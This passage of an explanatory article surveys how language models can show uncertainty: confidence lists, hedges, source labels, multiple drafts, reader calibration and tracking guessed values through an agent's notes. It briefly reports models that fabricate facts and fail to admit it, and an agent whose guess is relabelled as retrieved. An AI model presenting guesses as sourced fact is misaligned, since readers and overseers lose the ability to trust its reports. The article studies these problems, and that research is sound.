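The first term rewards a list with many correct answers, and the second penalises confidences that don't match the results. On medical cases where several diagnoses can be plausible, 77% of the diagnoses in lists of three were correct. When the researchers drew three samples from a model trained with the same kind of reward to give one answer, 65% were correct, and many were duplicates. The lists averaged 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for the three samples. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer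 model.

The method worked less well when information was missing. Puri and colleagues removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer trivia questions that each had one right answer. The model's three answers included the right one on fewer than 30% of questions, so their confidences should have added up to less than 0.3 on average, but they tended to add up to 1. As a result, the gap between confidence and accuracy for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. A reader who sees Siena 60%, Pisa 30% and Lucca 10% may conclude that the painter can't have come from Florence, although the model may just not have generated Florence as a candidate.

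A summary of samples is meant to match the model's distribution, whereas Puri and colleagues' reward pushes each confidence towards the answer's actual chance of being right. These targets are the same only if the model's vote shares are calibrated, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that they often aren't after post-training.

### A number or phrase on each claim

A model can keep one version of the text and mark each claim with how firmly it holds. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure whether such marks match the samples. A claim's confidence is the share of 20 resampled answers that don't contradict it. Its decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. The faithfulness of an answer with n claims is

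1 − (1/n) Σ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|.

About 70% of the samples contradict the birth year 1460, so the claim has a confidence of 0.3. Stating it without a hedge gives a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.3. If readers take "possibly born in 1460" to mean a 40% chance, the decisiveness is 0.4 and the faithfulness is 0.9.

Yona and colleagues compare models using a score that gives every confidence level equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, Gemini and GPT models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of two data sets, but the hedges were only weakly related to the models' confidence. The request also made the models decline about 10% of questions instead of 1%.

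An instruction to give less specific answers when unsure left the scores at 0.51 to 0.54. This isn't a fair test of broader statements, because a model could make its answers vague enough to be certain of them all, state them decisively, and still score about 0.5.

Newer models do somewhat better when prompted, and training helps more. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on their own sampled answers with hedges added, to teach them to hedge without changing which answers they give. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a confidence number after each sentence and rewarded numbers that matched the agreement among samples. Another language model then turns the numbers into phrases suited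 to the reader, so the style can change without retraining.

Their training has one further element. The model also predicts what share of its numbers are close to the sample agreement. If F is the predicted share and G the actual one, a score

Z = 1 − (F − G)²

measures how well the model judged itself. Among outputs with above-average faithfulness, the training signal for faithfulness is multiplied by 1 + Z, which favours those that the model also judged accurately. The table gives averages over ten data sets, using a refined version of the 2024 measure.

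| Model | Treatment | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | none | 0.60 | 31% |
| | Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuning | 0.66 | 31% |
| | reinforcement learning without Z | 0.77 | 40% |
| | reinforcement learning with Z | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | none | 0.54 | 55% |
| | Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuning | 0.67 | 38% |
| | reinforcement learning without Z | 0.51 | 59% |
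| | reinforcement learning with Z | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | prompt for faithful hedging | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | prompt for faithful hedging | 0.70 | 78% |

Rewriting the numbers as phrases hardly changed the results, which were 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. The small trained models report their uncertainty better than Gemini does, but they are wrong much more often.

Yona and colleagues (2026) explain that when a mark is faithful, "I am confident" means only that the model would probably give the same answer again. They argue that faithfulness is a realistic goal because it depends only on the model, not on the outside world. A model that is confident and wrong makes what they call an honest mistake, which only more knowledge can correct.

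Phrases are less precise than numbers, and models use them inconsistently. A model might use "probably" differently than people do, but a reader could learn its usage if it were consistent. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency with 13 models and 11 data sets. They calculated the average confidence behind each phrase on one data set and used it to predict the model's confidence in other sentences containing that phrase. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on new questions from the same data set and 0.26 on other data sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases also differed very little in the confidence behind them.

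The order of Qwen3-32B's hedging phrases changed considerably between data sets, with a rank correlation of 0.27. The correlation was 0.88 when Liu and Cohan also counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. A reader can therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but little from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably".

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a lexicon that gives each phrase a distribution of perceived confidence instead of one number, which allows for differences in how readers interpret it. But the ratings come from language models, so the distributions may not match how people read the phrases.

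Marks on single claims, like claim scores, leave out how the claims are related, so nothing in the museum's passage shows that the birth year and the age are either both right or both wrong.

### Naming the source

Except for source labels, the first five forms differ mainly in how much of the spread they show. Source labels show the basis of a claim and none of the spread. A reader who sees "retrieved from the contract" knows which document to open, and one who sees "recalled, no document" knows that there is none.

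A program can check some of these labels because it has a record of which documents it put in the prompt and can search the contract for the year 1480. It can't check in the same way whether the model recalled 1460 from a biography or made it up, because the label is itself generated text. Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper cites an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues in which models learned to report their own deliberate safety violations, but this didn't carry over to fabrications. A safer scheme uses "retrieved" only when the program has found the supporting passage and labels every other claim "filled in". Well-known facts then carry the same label as guesses, so filled-in claims also need a measure of spread.

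Labels can also give the reason for a doubt, which a single confidence of 30% does not. A reader who sees "it depends which painter of that name you mean" can clarify the question, and one who sees "no birth record" can search an archive.

### Several complete drafts

Complete drafts preserve the most information, because each draft keeps its birth year, age and interpretation together. They are also the easiest to produce, since the museum only has to sample the whole report several times. But the reader has to read every draft and look for differences. With few drafts, some alternatives will be missing. A birth year with a probability of 15% has a 61% chance of appearing in none of three drafts and a 20% chance of appearing in none of ten.

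Readers may also choose the draft they like best, which turns multiple imputation back into single imputation. Drafts therefore suit a program that calculates something from each one better than a visitor reading a wall label. The museum can keep the drafts on file and publish a short version with one of the other marks.

### Do readers use the marks?

An answer that matches the sampled distribution helps little if readers ignore or misread it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, made the reader's judgment the target of training. Suppose a visitor reads the museum's biography and is later asked for the painter's birth year. The visitor assigns a probability to each possible year, and the text is *linguistically calibrated* if forecasts like this are calibrated.

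Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) first writes many paragraphs on the same subject. A stronger model summarises them into one, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appears. The researchers fine-tune Llama 2 on these summaries. They then train it with reinforcement learning, where the reward for a text is log f, and f is the probability that a simulated reader gives the right answer to a question after reading the text.

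This reward is highest on average when the reader's probabilities are the true ones. If the table of birth years is correct, a visitor who copies the weighted alternatives has an expected score of −1.57. A visitor who reads only "born in 1460", gives that year 90% and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other four years has an expected score of −2.61.

Band and colleagues tested the texts on crowdworkers, who saw a paragraph and a related trivia question. The workers' forecasts were significantly better calibrated and at least as accurate with the marked texts as with texts from a model trained only to be correct. In biographies, which were not part of the training, the claims themselves were also more accurate. Band and colleagues attribute this partly to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

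The workers were told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, so the test shows that people can read probabilities off a text, but not that they weigh those probabilities sensibly against their own knowledge or act on them. There is less evidence on how people behave. A user study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), cited by Yona and colleagues (2024), suggests that expressions of uncertainty can reduce overreliance on a model's answers.

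Listed alternatives can mislead even careful readers. One sample biography from Band and colleagues' model listed Ireland and Scotland as places the racing-car designer Rory Byrne might have come from, but he was born in South Africa.

Too many marks could also put readers off. Raters in Liu and colleagues' study preferred the rewritten hedges to those from Eikema and colleagues' method in 95 to 98% of comparisons, on criteria such as naturalness and helpfulness. This was largely because the older method repeated the same phrases, so the preference doesn't show that the rewritten hedges would have led raters to better decisions. Yona and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that users may prefer decisive answers, but they reply that a mark can be attached to just one date or one line of code, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

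Kim and colleagues point out that when an error sounds certain, the wording gives the reader no reason to check it, so the marks are most useful on those errors. But the detection methods they tested gave higher scores to answers that already expressed doubt than to confident errors. A program that used such a detector to place marks would often put them where the wording had already warned the reader.

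### Carrying the mark through later steps

Even a good mark can disappear when somebody copies the value. Statisticians know this problem from clinical trials. When a patient drops out after week 4, an old method called last observation carried forward copies the week-4 measurement into all the later weeks, which makes the patient appear stable. *Ad-hoc solutions* notes that the analysis should then distinguish real values from copied ones, but that analysts typically don't.

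The same thing can happen in the notes of an *agent*, a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine. Suppose the museum's agent writes "born c. 1460 (guess)" in its notes, and a later step shortens this to "born 1460". When the agent searches its notes the next day, it finds the year in a file, so a label that records only the latest source would read "retrieved". The label should instead name the original basis, the model's guess. If the year has spread to three files, their agreement isn't evidence either, because all three copies come from a single draw.

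Flagging filled-in values is not enough when other values are calculated from them. Suppose the museum finds a burial record from 1510. The painter's age at the commission and age at death both depend on the filled-in birth year, so both should be flagged. A rule that flags everything calculated from a flagged value would also flag their difference, the number of years between the commission and the burial. But that number is exactly 30, because the birth year cancels out. Repeating the calculation with each drawn birth year correctly gives varying ages and a constant difference of 30.

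| Draw | Birth year | Age in 1480 | Age in 1510 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1460 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 1450 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 1440 | 40 | 70 | 30 |

Passing on a standard deviation instead of the draws would also cause an error here. Each age has a standard deviation of 7.1 years, and a program that treated the two ages as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 10 years for their difference instead of 0. The program has to use the same draw of the birth year throughout each completed copy, as multiple imputation does.

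An entry in the agent's notes could therefore store the drawn years, the flag, the original basis and a list of the statements that depend on the year. If the museum later finds a baptismal record from 1445, the agent replaces the draws with the documented year, removes the flag and updates every statement on the list. The age at the commission becomes 35, and the agent deletes the sentence about a prodigy. Without the list, the agent could correct the birth year but leave the old interpretation in place.

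The mark can also guide the agent's next step. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent needs to track its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust what it finds. Current search agents often look up facts they could have given correctly without searching. A wide spread of birth years would be a reason to search the baptismal registers, whereas the contract's date needs no further search. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single answer by prompting a reasoning model to hedge each uncertain step. However, uncertainty faded quickly after a fabrication in Chakrabarti's experiments, so a hedge in the text may not be enough to keep the model uncertain, and an important conclusion still needs a separate run for each draw.

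The published biography should also mark 1460 as filled in. If it gives the year without a mark, other writers may copy it, and it may enter the training text of later models. Those models could then give 1460 in every sample, and a researcher who asked several of them would find that they agreed.
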